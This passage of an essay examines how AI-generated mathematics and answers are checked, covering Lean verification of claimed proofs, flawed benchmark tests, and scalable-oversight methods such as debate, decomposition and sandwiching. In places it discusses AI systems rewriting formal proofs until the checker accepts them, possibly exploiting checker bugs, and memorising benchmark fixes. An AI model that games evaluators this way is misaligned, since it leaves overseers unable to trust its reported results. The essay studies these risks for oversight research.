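On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that, according to the proof, the equations occasionally "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a Lean version.

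Mathematicians mostly accepted the theorem within two weeks. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that Lean had accepted the code and that the community therefore seemed to consider the proof correct. He also said that "the paper is not written for humans" and didn't yet teach them much. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any understanding from it.

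OpenAI may not have understood the proof either. The first reports said the proof used a method two Spanish mathematicians had developed. By October, several experts who had read it thought it used a different method and resembled theirs only superficially, according to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Two proofs of one theorem

If Lean accepted the code, one might suppose that the 166 pages were correct as well. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why this doesn't follow. They begin with a small example, the claim that

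$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a bad proof of it. The bad proof gives the factorisation as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that neither factor is ever negative in this range. Both statements are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

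The researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the bad proof in Lean. The chatbot returned a proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who heard only that the proof had "passed Lean" would have believed the original argument was sound. In another example, the chatbot replaced a correct argument with a different correct one.

This is to be expected, because such systems revise the Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it resembles the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, a faithful translation fails and a repaired one succeeds. The procedure is a form of optimisation against the evaluator, but Lean's result is correct for the theorem. People go wrong when they treat that result as a check of the written proof.

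OpenAI's proof contains a mismatch of this kind at Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an operation N, which takes the derivative of a function F in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹, which undoes that. The written lemma says that

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

where the norm on each side measures the largest size of a function and its derivatives up to the order shown. To limit m derivatives of the result, one needs limits on m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5:

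$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

So the Lean result is weaker, because it demands more and delivers the same.

The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both versions break F into waves of different frequencies. Each bounded derivative of F shrinks the high-frequency waves by one power of the frequency. Each derivative of the result enlarges them by one power, and undoing N adds another. With m + 4 derivatives, the waves shrink like one over the cube of the frequency, and with m + 5, like one over the fourth power. In two dimensions, any power above the second keeps the total finite, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The written lemma therefore looks right, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it. The difference may not matter for the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order.

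Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch, in a bound on an effect of the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the discrepancy took two weeks of detailed checking to find and that OpenAI confirmed it.

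OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI had described the code as formalising the "results" in its papers, which could refer just to the theorems, not their proofs. Its explanation is plausible, but it means human reviewers still have to check most of the reasoning in the 166 pages, in the usual slow way.

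The paper also claims, more generally, that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers. No such n exists, since every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation can therefore set n to 0, and Lean will accept proofs about it. A person can spot the problem in this example, but Bastounis and colleagues construct a family of similar definitions for which no general procedure can determine whether n exists. The same limit applies to human translators who follow a fixed procedure. Like the theorems about safe data distributions, this one concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often ordinary papers contain such definitions.

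### What accepting a proof used to mean

For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a long proof was to follow it. A mathematician who accepted one normally believed the theorem, endorsed the written argument and had learned something about why the theorem was true. With the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true while remaining unsure of the written argument and learning nothing about fluids. An evaluator trained on a century of journals' decisions to accept or reject proofs could have learned to accept a proof for any one of these three reasons.

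(The separation had begun earlier. In 1976, a computer checked well over a thousand cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, and some mathematicians complained that they had learned little from it.)

Mathematicians responded by stating the standards they cared about. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, warned that automated techniques can produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. The warning also covered formal proofs, where the difficulty is translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and feared that mass-produced true-or-false verdicts could damage the field.

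Fields medallists aren't neutral about a machine that solves famous problems, and their statement came after the event, but it fits what mathematicians said about the proof itself. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, in IBTimes Australia, reports that the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet and win general acceptance, and that at least two years must pass after publication. The rules as reported don't settle whether mathematicians should "accept" a proof that they believe but can't follow.

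The question became more pressing as the amount of new work grew. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. By mid-November, three of the papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had come with Lean code.

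Three retractions in five weeks don't give us an error rate, since few people can have read most of the papers. The retractions also don't show that the other 45% are safe. Xena warns that Lean code from an AI system needs several further tests before anyone relies on it, and says that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. Other Lean users worried about the pace. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but says that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

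### Proving the right theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches what people intended, and AI systems have not been reliable at that.

In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, went through those statements and reported that he couldn't find one without a fatal error. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems. McCarthy's finding concerns only one book, but it is a good example of AI judges approving work that an informed person rejected on inspection, even though every line had compiled.

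A statement can also be faithful to the official wording and still disappoint people who care about the problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof lets an external force push the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording permits this, but mathematicians were more interested in what happens without one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no external force. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

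The longest dispute over a statement concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. They trust its predictions, but nobody had shown that the theory was mathematically well defined in the required sense. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. The company gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they checked it. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians called for the manuscript to be released immediately.

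On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee's members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

The committee explained its delay in a statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). Its members wrote that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but that it is hard to determine whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's first theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. If the physicists had checked only whether the code compiled, they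 would have approved the weaker theorem.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks the result still falls short. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory, and he says OpenAI hasn't established them. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that description with Edward Witten, is on the committee, and Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither fact shows that the proof meets the terms of the prize. But mathematicians who disagree about the description can ask Jaffe and Witten about it, while the justices in the thermal imager case couldn't ask the people who wrote the Fourth Amendment.

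### Where agreement held

The best evidence for formal checking also came in November. On the same day as the fluids paper, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. He said he wasn't yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

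The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certification had four parts. First, to make sure the statement was right, they used one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted and that was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Second, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Fourth, several checking programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

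Such precautions would have seemed excessive for a proof written by a person. Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, and a model trained to make Lean accept its work might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, in several languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The final checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

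Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. Mathematicians disagreed sharply about whether Alpöge should have published it, which they could do without disputing the theorem. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he tells his own students that understanding is the goal.

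So a check that people had trusted on proofs they could read also worked on a proof that nobody could read. It worked because the kernel applies the same few rules to every line and its designers know what those rules are, not because Lean had agreed with mathematicians on a large sample of earlier proofs. In this respect, the kernel is more like a pocket calculator than an AI judge. Premise 3 was true because people had fixed the statement before anyone had a proof, and premise 4 was true because the kernel could check a proof of any length against that statement. The company can't get the same assurance for its contract amendments, because nobody can define "a good amendment" in Lean.

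### Answer keys that rejected correct work

Software tests look like a halfway case. They give a definite result and don't become less reliable with use, but someone has to decide what they check. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, contains 500 real faults from open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the fault, and has to repair the fault. The benchmark then runs tests taken from the repair that the project's developers adopted. Those tests had to fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' repair, so for each problem they had agreed with the developers about those two programs. In 2024, OpenAI also had programmers screen the problems to remove unfair tests.

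In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, the 27.6% that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular fix. For instance, one set of tests required a new function to have a name that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

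The audit covered 138 problems on which models did badly, so the rate of flawed tests among the other 362 is probably much lower. But 59.4% of the audited problems is 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is enough to show why the flaws mattered more as models improved. Suppose that flawed tests reject every correct repair and are spread evenly over easy and hard problems.

| Problems the model really solves | Score the benchmark reports | Share of reported failures that are the tests' fault |
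|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 80% | 67% | 40% |
| 95% | 79% | 76% |
| 100% | 84% | 100% |

About one in 25 of the weakest model's failures is due to a flawed test, but by the fourth row the share is three in four. The tests' agreement with a careful engineer also falls, from 97% in the top row to 84% in the bottom one, even though the tests are the same. A weak model mostly writes bad repairs, which both good and flawed tests reject. Flawed tests make many errors only when a model writes many correct repairs, some of them unlike the original.

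In practice, flawed tests still accept the original repair. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair, including the name of the new function, can pass a test that rejects an equally good repair using another name. Some of the highest scores may therefore be partly due to memorization.

OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of progress and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. It audited SWE-bench Pro as well in July 2026.

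Mathematical benchmarks had a related problem. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, and a program marks models' answers against an answer key. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 of the original 50 in the hardest tier. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When a model solves so few problems, a wrong key is hard to notice because the model's answer would probably have been wrong anyway. When several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key, people have a reason to check the key. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version.

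The errors came from the evaluator in the software benchmark and from the designer in FrontierMath. The developers' tests rejected repairs that the developers themselves would have approved. When a FrontierMath key was wrong, the marking program repeated the designer's mistake, so even perfect agreement between the program and the key would not have prevented the error.

These problems can arise without superhuman outputs. Ordinary engineers could see that the rejected repairs worked once they read them, and mathematicians could correct the answer keys. The repairs were novel only in that they differed from what the test writers had pictured. The imaginary company would have the same problem if it judged the new chatbot's software repairs with tests that its programmers had written around the old chatbot's repairs. With the old chatbot, a failed test almost always meant a bad repair, and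 the staff might keep assuming this for months.

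## Methods for carrying agreement into new cases

The company could improve its software tests by hiring better engineers to write them. That won't work for the tax advice, which its staff can't check, or for the haggling, where there may be nothing to check against. Researchers have proposed methods for both problems. The first four methods in the table help an evaluator apply a standard that already covers the case, which supports premise 4. The last three help the designer work out what the standard should say, which supports premise 3.

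| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | A question too hard to judge whole | Answers to smaller questions, then a combined verdict | The smaller questions cover everything that matters |
| Debate | An answer, with arguments for and against it | A weaker judge's verdict | The judge can check the arguments |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker evaluator's verdicts | A stronger evaluator | The stronger one won't learn the weaker one's errors |
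| Belief modelling | Verdicts, and a model of what the evaluator believed | The values behind the verdicts | The evaluator notices every kind of flaw at least sometimes |
| Asking the designer | A case that the system flags as new | A ruling | The system can recognise new cases, and the designer understands them |
| Case-by-case specification | Rulings and the reasons for them | A revised document | Later readers will apply it as its writers would |
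| Value generalisation | People's verdicts on unusual cases | A system that extends concepts as people would | There is one way in which they would |

### Splitting the question

A customer moves from Portugal to Canada in June, sells her old flat in August and asks the chatbot where she owes tax. The staff can't judge the answer as a whole, but they could check whether it gives the right date for her move, quotes the tax treaty accurately and adds up the figures correctly. In *decomposition*, a person or a model splits a hard question into parts like these, people or models answer the parts, and somebody combines the results.

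Small errors can accumulate. If a verdict depends on 50 checks and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 50 are right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

although some of the errors wouldn't change the verdict.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried decomposition on questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident about. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual research, but it didn't rise on three tests of detecting deception.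 Each test supplied only about 10 to 30 questions, so the gains are rough estimates.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks for the deception tests asked what a conversation was about but not whether the AI system in it was behaving deceptively. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as losing the purpose of the evaluation when the task is split. The same could happen with the Portuguese flat. If nobody includes a question about the filing deadline, every check can pass while the customer still pays a penalty.

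### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The three researchers hoped the judge could recognise a good refutation even without being able to find it alone. For example, a judge who would never have thought of a filing deadline can look it up after one of the systems mentions it.

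Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles whose answers a program could check. A stronger model, the *proposer*, wrote an answer and argued for it. Another copy of that model, the *critic*, assessed the answer and argued for or against it accordingly. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also evaluated answers with only the proposer's argument. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

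The table gives the change in this score when the critic took part. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
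| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the bottom two rows could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five rows, so that alone wasn't enough for the critic to help.

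Where debate did help, it lowered the rate at which judges approved incorrect answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. That matters for training because a model learns to repeat mistakes that earn approval. The exchanges after the opening statements contributed almost nothing. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time, so the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

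The researchers acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell how much each one matters. They recommend checking whether the critic beats the judge on the intended task. For that, the company would need tax answers it already knew to be right or wrong, which it would also need to test its judge directly.

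People are a harder case because they often arrive with an opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and another copy argued for a false one. The researchers designed the study so that about half of the judges would start with a mistaken general belief. After reading a debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance can explain.

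This is progress, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The group that read debates also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Another experiment bears more directly on novel outputs. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the increase was not statistically significant in its own test, so each new claim may need its own debate.

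Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. A weighted vote among several people raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In varied panels, they gave up wrong answers more often.

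### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, as Oh, Song and Yun (2025) define it in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a stronger model that learns from a weaker one ends up better than its teacher. A team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns made the idea well known in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, as a stand-in for people who train systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, with the best method, GPT-4 reached about the level of GPT-3.5. It did much less well at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The team measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

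$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

A student model can outperform its teacher because some of the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn. If a tired employee mislabels one answer in five at random, her errors follow no pattern, so a model trained on her labels will mostly learn the right rule. But if she consistently mislabels answers about filing deadlines, the model can learn that mistake too. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work in which students inherit such systematic errors unless the structure of the data allows a correction, and experiments in which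 the errors grew much worse when the data changed. Its own remedy is to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the data change, as they do in new cases, the simple version of the method often leaves the strong model worse than its weak teachers. Their version uses several weak teachers and lets the strong model learn how much weight to give each one, and it did over 30% better than the alternatives on new kinds of data. Oh and colleagues analysed very simple networks mathematically and found that, with plenty of data, the strong model corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training goes on too long. It is difficult for a developer to know when to stop without correct labels.

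A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes agrees with the teacher less often, so the improvement would appear as a fault on the company's dashboard.

### Interpreting mistaken verdicts

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to learn from evaluators' verdicts even when those verdicts are mistaken. In an early experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only hovering in front of it. Ordinary training would reinforce the hovering. But a developer who knew that these people believed the hand was holding the ball could conclude that they liked grasping, and reward grasping instead.

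Lang and Forré describe an output by its features, such as "valid code" or "contains a security hole". Let λ be how strongly a feature is actually present, ε how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R how much the evaluator values it. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_f \lambda_f R_f \qquad \text{evaluator's mark} = \sum_f \varepsilon_f R_f$$

The method infers the values R from the marks and the beliefs, then applies R to the features that are actually present.

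Suppose a programmer gives 4 marks to code she thinks is valid, and −6 to valid code in which she has spotted a security hole. The hole must be worth −10 to her. She then gives 4 marks to another piece of valid code because she has missed its hole. By her own values, that code should get −6. The method can correct her mark as long as something else detects the hole.

If she never spots a hole in the code she marks, nobody can infer from her marks how much she minds holes. Even a positive value for holes would fit her marks, and a system trained on that value would add holes deliberately. She can miss some flaws, but she has to notice every kind at least occasionally. The method has no data on flaws that no person could recognise.

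Someone also has to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a capable model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might miss the same things people do. Their work is theoretical, and they call these suggestions preliminary. Prompting may change the model's output without changing what it represents internally.

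### What the small questions still require

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* observes that methods like these "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". Bowkis and colleagues point out that decomposition and debate assume a single person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In a safety assessment, one of those questions might be how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model. That judgement is still hard to supervise, and experts may disagree about it.

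As Bowkis and colleagues note, decomposition helps whenever people judge the parts better than the whole, even if they judge the parts imperfectly. Whether they do so in safety research is an open question. Putting the parts back together may be harder. A debate typically reduces a claim to steps of an argument that either hold or don't, while a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows. Existing methods have no good way to combine such probabilities.

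The small questions must also have answers. Suppose the company stages a debate about whether the chatbot may tell customers' AI agents the lowest price it would accept. The proposer argues that customers will save money, and the critic argues that the company will lose money. The judge finds that both claims are true but still has to decide whose money matters more. Elasky and colleagues' test of a useful critic doesn't apply here, because nobody can be better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones when no verdict is right or wrong yet. The debate would still end in a verdict, and a developer who trained a model on that verdict would be treating it as correct.

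### Asking about new cases

Alternatively, the system can ask the company. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), gives a mathematical account of when an instruction leaves something to ask about. In its example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. The objective ranks dirt above grass but doesn't mention lava, because there was none where the designer tested it. A robot that takes the objective literally may walk into any lava it encounters.

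Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted in the original situation, and nowhere else:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the true objective, $\tilde w$ is the written one and $\tilde M$ is the original landscape. The designer would probably have written the same objective whether lava was terrible, harmless or wonderful, because lava's value made no difference to how the robot behaved on grass and dirt. The written objective therefore leaves the robot uncertain about lava, so a cautious robot goes around the lava or asks.

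The company could read its guidelines in the same way. Its staff wrote them for human customers, so they are good evidence about how frank to be with people but poor evidence about AI agents. This is more sensible than assuming that a document covers everything. But too much caution has a drawback, since the robot would avoid a bridge for the same reason that it avoids lava.

The robot also has to detect that lava is new. If its camera registers the lava as reddish dirt, the written objective seems to cover it. Even with a fairly good detector of new cases, most alarms will be false, because most cases aren't new. If 1,000 of the company's 100,000 monthly answers raise a new question, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 5,750 answers. Only about one in seven of those will raise a new question, and the detector will miss 200 answers that do.

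Xu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well a model's own confidence works as a detector. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and people were right. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. Using the model's confidence to choose which questions to send raised it only to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The questions had known answers, so the experiment tested whether the model could recognise its own errors. That isn't quite the same as recognising a gap in a standard, but there is no obvious reason to expect gaps to be easier to spot.

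Even when the system asks at the right moment, the designer may not understand the case. Staff who rule on haggling will usually see a summary, and whoever writes it has already chosen which features matter. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes brought him a plucked chicken. Anyone who saw the chicken would know it was not human, but someone who read only an accurate description of a small, pale biped without feathers might well have ruled that it was.

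### Rulings that accumulate

The company can add each ruling and the reason for it to the guidelines, so that it guides later cases as a court precedent does. After each change, the company can rerun the judge on old cases to see which verdicts differ. If an amendment about AI agents changes 15 verdicts on the 300 billing answers, either the wording is careless or the staff have changed their minds about billing too. This kind of criteria drift is easy to miss without comparing the versions.

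Adding rulings covers more cases, but readers still have to decide how each ruling applies to new cases. OpenAI's specification already contains worked examples, but it wasn't obvious whether the one about a tobacco company applied to an essay against vaccines.

Researchers who work on *value generalisation* want AI systems to extend values to new cases themselves, in the way people would. Armstrong's concept extrapolation is one version, and Carlsmith's human-like philosophy has a similar aim. The system would have to notice that a situation doesn't fit its existing concepts, work out which features matter, and then weigh them. Language models have read a great deal of moral argument, so the weighing is probably the easiest part for them, but it does little good if the model has missed a feature that matters.

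Developers could collect people's verdicts on unusual cases, train a system to predict those verdicts, and hold some cases back as a test. But the test would leave out the cases that matter most, which are the ones nobody has thought of. Strange scenarios may also look artificial, in which case a model might learn to behave well only when a scenario looks like a test.

Even if a system became very good at predicting the designer's rulings, the company would still have to ask the designer about some of the new cases, since that is the only way to check whether the predictions are right. It would have to keep asking, because people's values change.

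### A treatment for dementia

An output can be both novel and superhuman. Suppose an AI system designs a treatment that regrows brain tissue in people with severe dementia, and a hospital's ethics board has to decide whether to offer it. The board's AI judge, which agreed with the board on 500 earlier treatments, recommends approval. In all 500 cases, patients regained either both their reasoning and their memories or neither. The new tissue should restore reasoning but may hold few of the patient's memories, so a woman might be able to run her business again but not recognise her husband.

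Nobody on the board can tell how many memories will survive, or whether the tissue will turn cancerous in ten years. Methods that extend competence could help. A model could split the forecast into questions about cell growth, dosage and animal trials, and a critic could point out that the animals were too young for the results to apply. With luck, the board would get a sound estimate that two-thirds of patients will lose most of their memories, but it would still not know whether to call those patients cured.

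The 500 earlier verdicts can't show how much reasoning and memory are each worth either, even if someone interprets them by Lang and Forré's method, because they reveal only the combined value. If that is 10, reasoning could be worth 10 and memory 0, or reasoning 2 and memory 8. A treatment that restores only reasoning would get 10 marks in the first case and 2 in the second. A stronger model that learned from the board's verdicts would have no more information than this.

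Suppose the board starts with the standard instead. Its members read a summary of the treatment, talk to families and rule that it is acceptable as long as patients are glad of it afterwards. That settles what the hospital cares about. But the summary wrongly predicts that most patients will return to normal family life, and nobody on the board can see the error, so the treatment they approve is not the one patients will get. Their test may also be unsound, because the treatment rebuilds the brain, which patients use to judge whether they are glad. The hospital would need neuroscience, rather than another ruling from the board, to find out whether the treatment leaves people content no matter what has happened to them.

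The board would do better to use both kinds of method in turn. Before anyone tells it which outcome to expect, it could decide what to do if a tenth, half or nine-tenths of patients lose most of their memories, so that a persuasive forecast can't influence its rulings. Debates and small trials could then help show which outcome is likely. This works only for outcomes someone thought to list. If the trial patients remember everything but feel that it all happened to someone else, the board will have a new question to settle and will need help understanding it.

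### Measuring agreement on new outputs

The company measured its 92% agreement on the old chatbot's answers, so it should at least measure again whenever the chatbot changes. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained did worse on answers from newer models, and the company's judge may too. The new measurement needs a third option besides approve and reject for the many answers the staff can't judge. Say they read 300 answers, feel able to judge 180 and agree with the AI judge on 165 of those. Leaving out the other 120 gives 165/180, or 92%, the same as the old figure. A more informative dashboard would show agreement on 55% of the answers, disagreement on 5% and no usable verdict on the other 40%.

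The company can also search for disputed answers, as researchers did with controversial stimuli. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) put the same questions to two expert models and kept only those on which the models disagreed without being told to. If the company's judge and one from another developer disagree on 500 of 10,000 tax answers, and the company's judge is wrong on 200 of those, a tax lawyer who reads the 500 will find all 200 errors. If she read 500 answers picked at random instead, she would find about ten of them.

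To find the errors that both judges make, the company needs people who know more than its staff. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts supervise an AI system that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts. The experts' answers stay hidden until the end. The 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, whose transcripts Recchia and colleagues later reexamined, was an early test of sandwiching. The company could pay tax lawyers to answer 200 questions, then have its staff judge the chatbot's advice on them with a critic's help, without seeing the lawyers' answers. The staff and the AI judge share a blind spot if they often agree with each other and disagree with the lawyers.

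Sandwiching needs experts who know the answers, so it can't directly test advice that no expert could judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using finished research projects, whose results are known but too recent for a model to have trained on. Concluding from either test that a method works on harder outputs is still an extrapolation, much like going from billing answers to tax advice. Running the test with several sizes of gap between overseer and system could at least show a company how quickly its own method deteriorates. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that did this with four games, including debate. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

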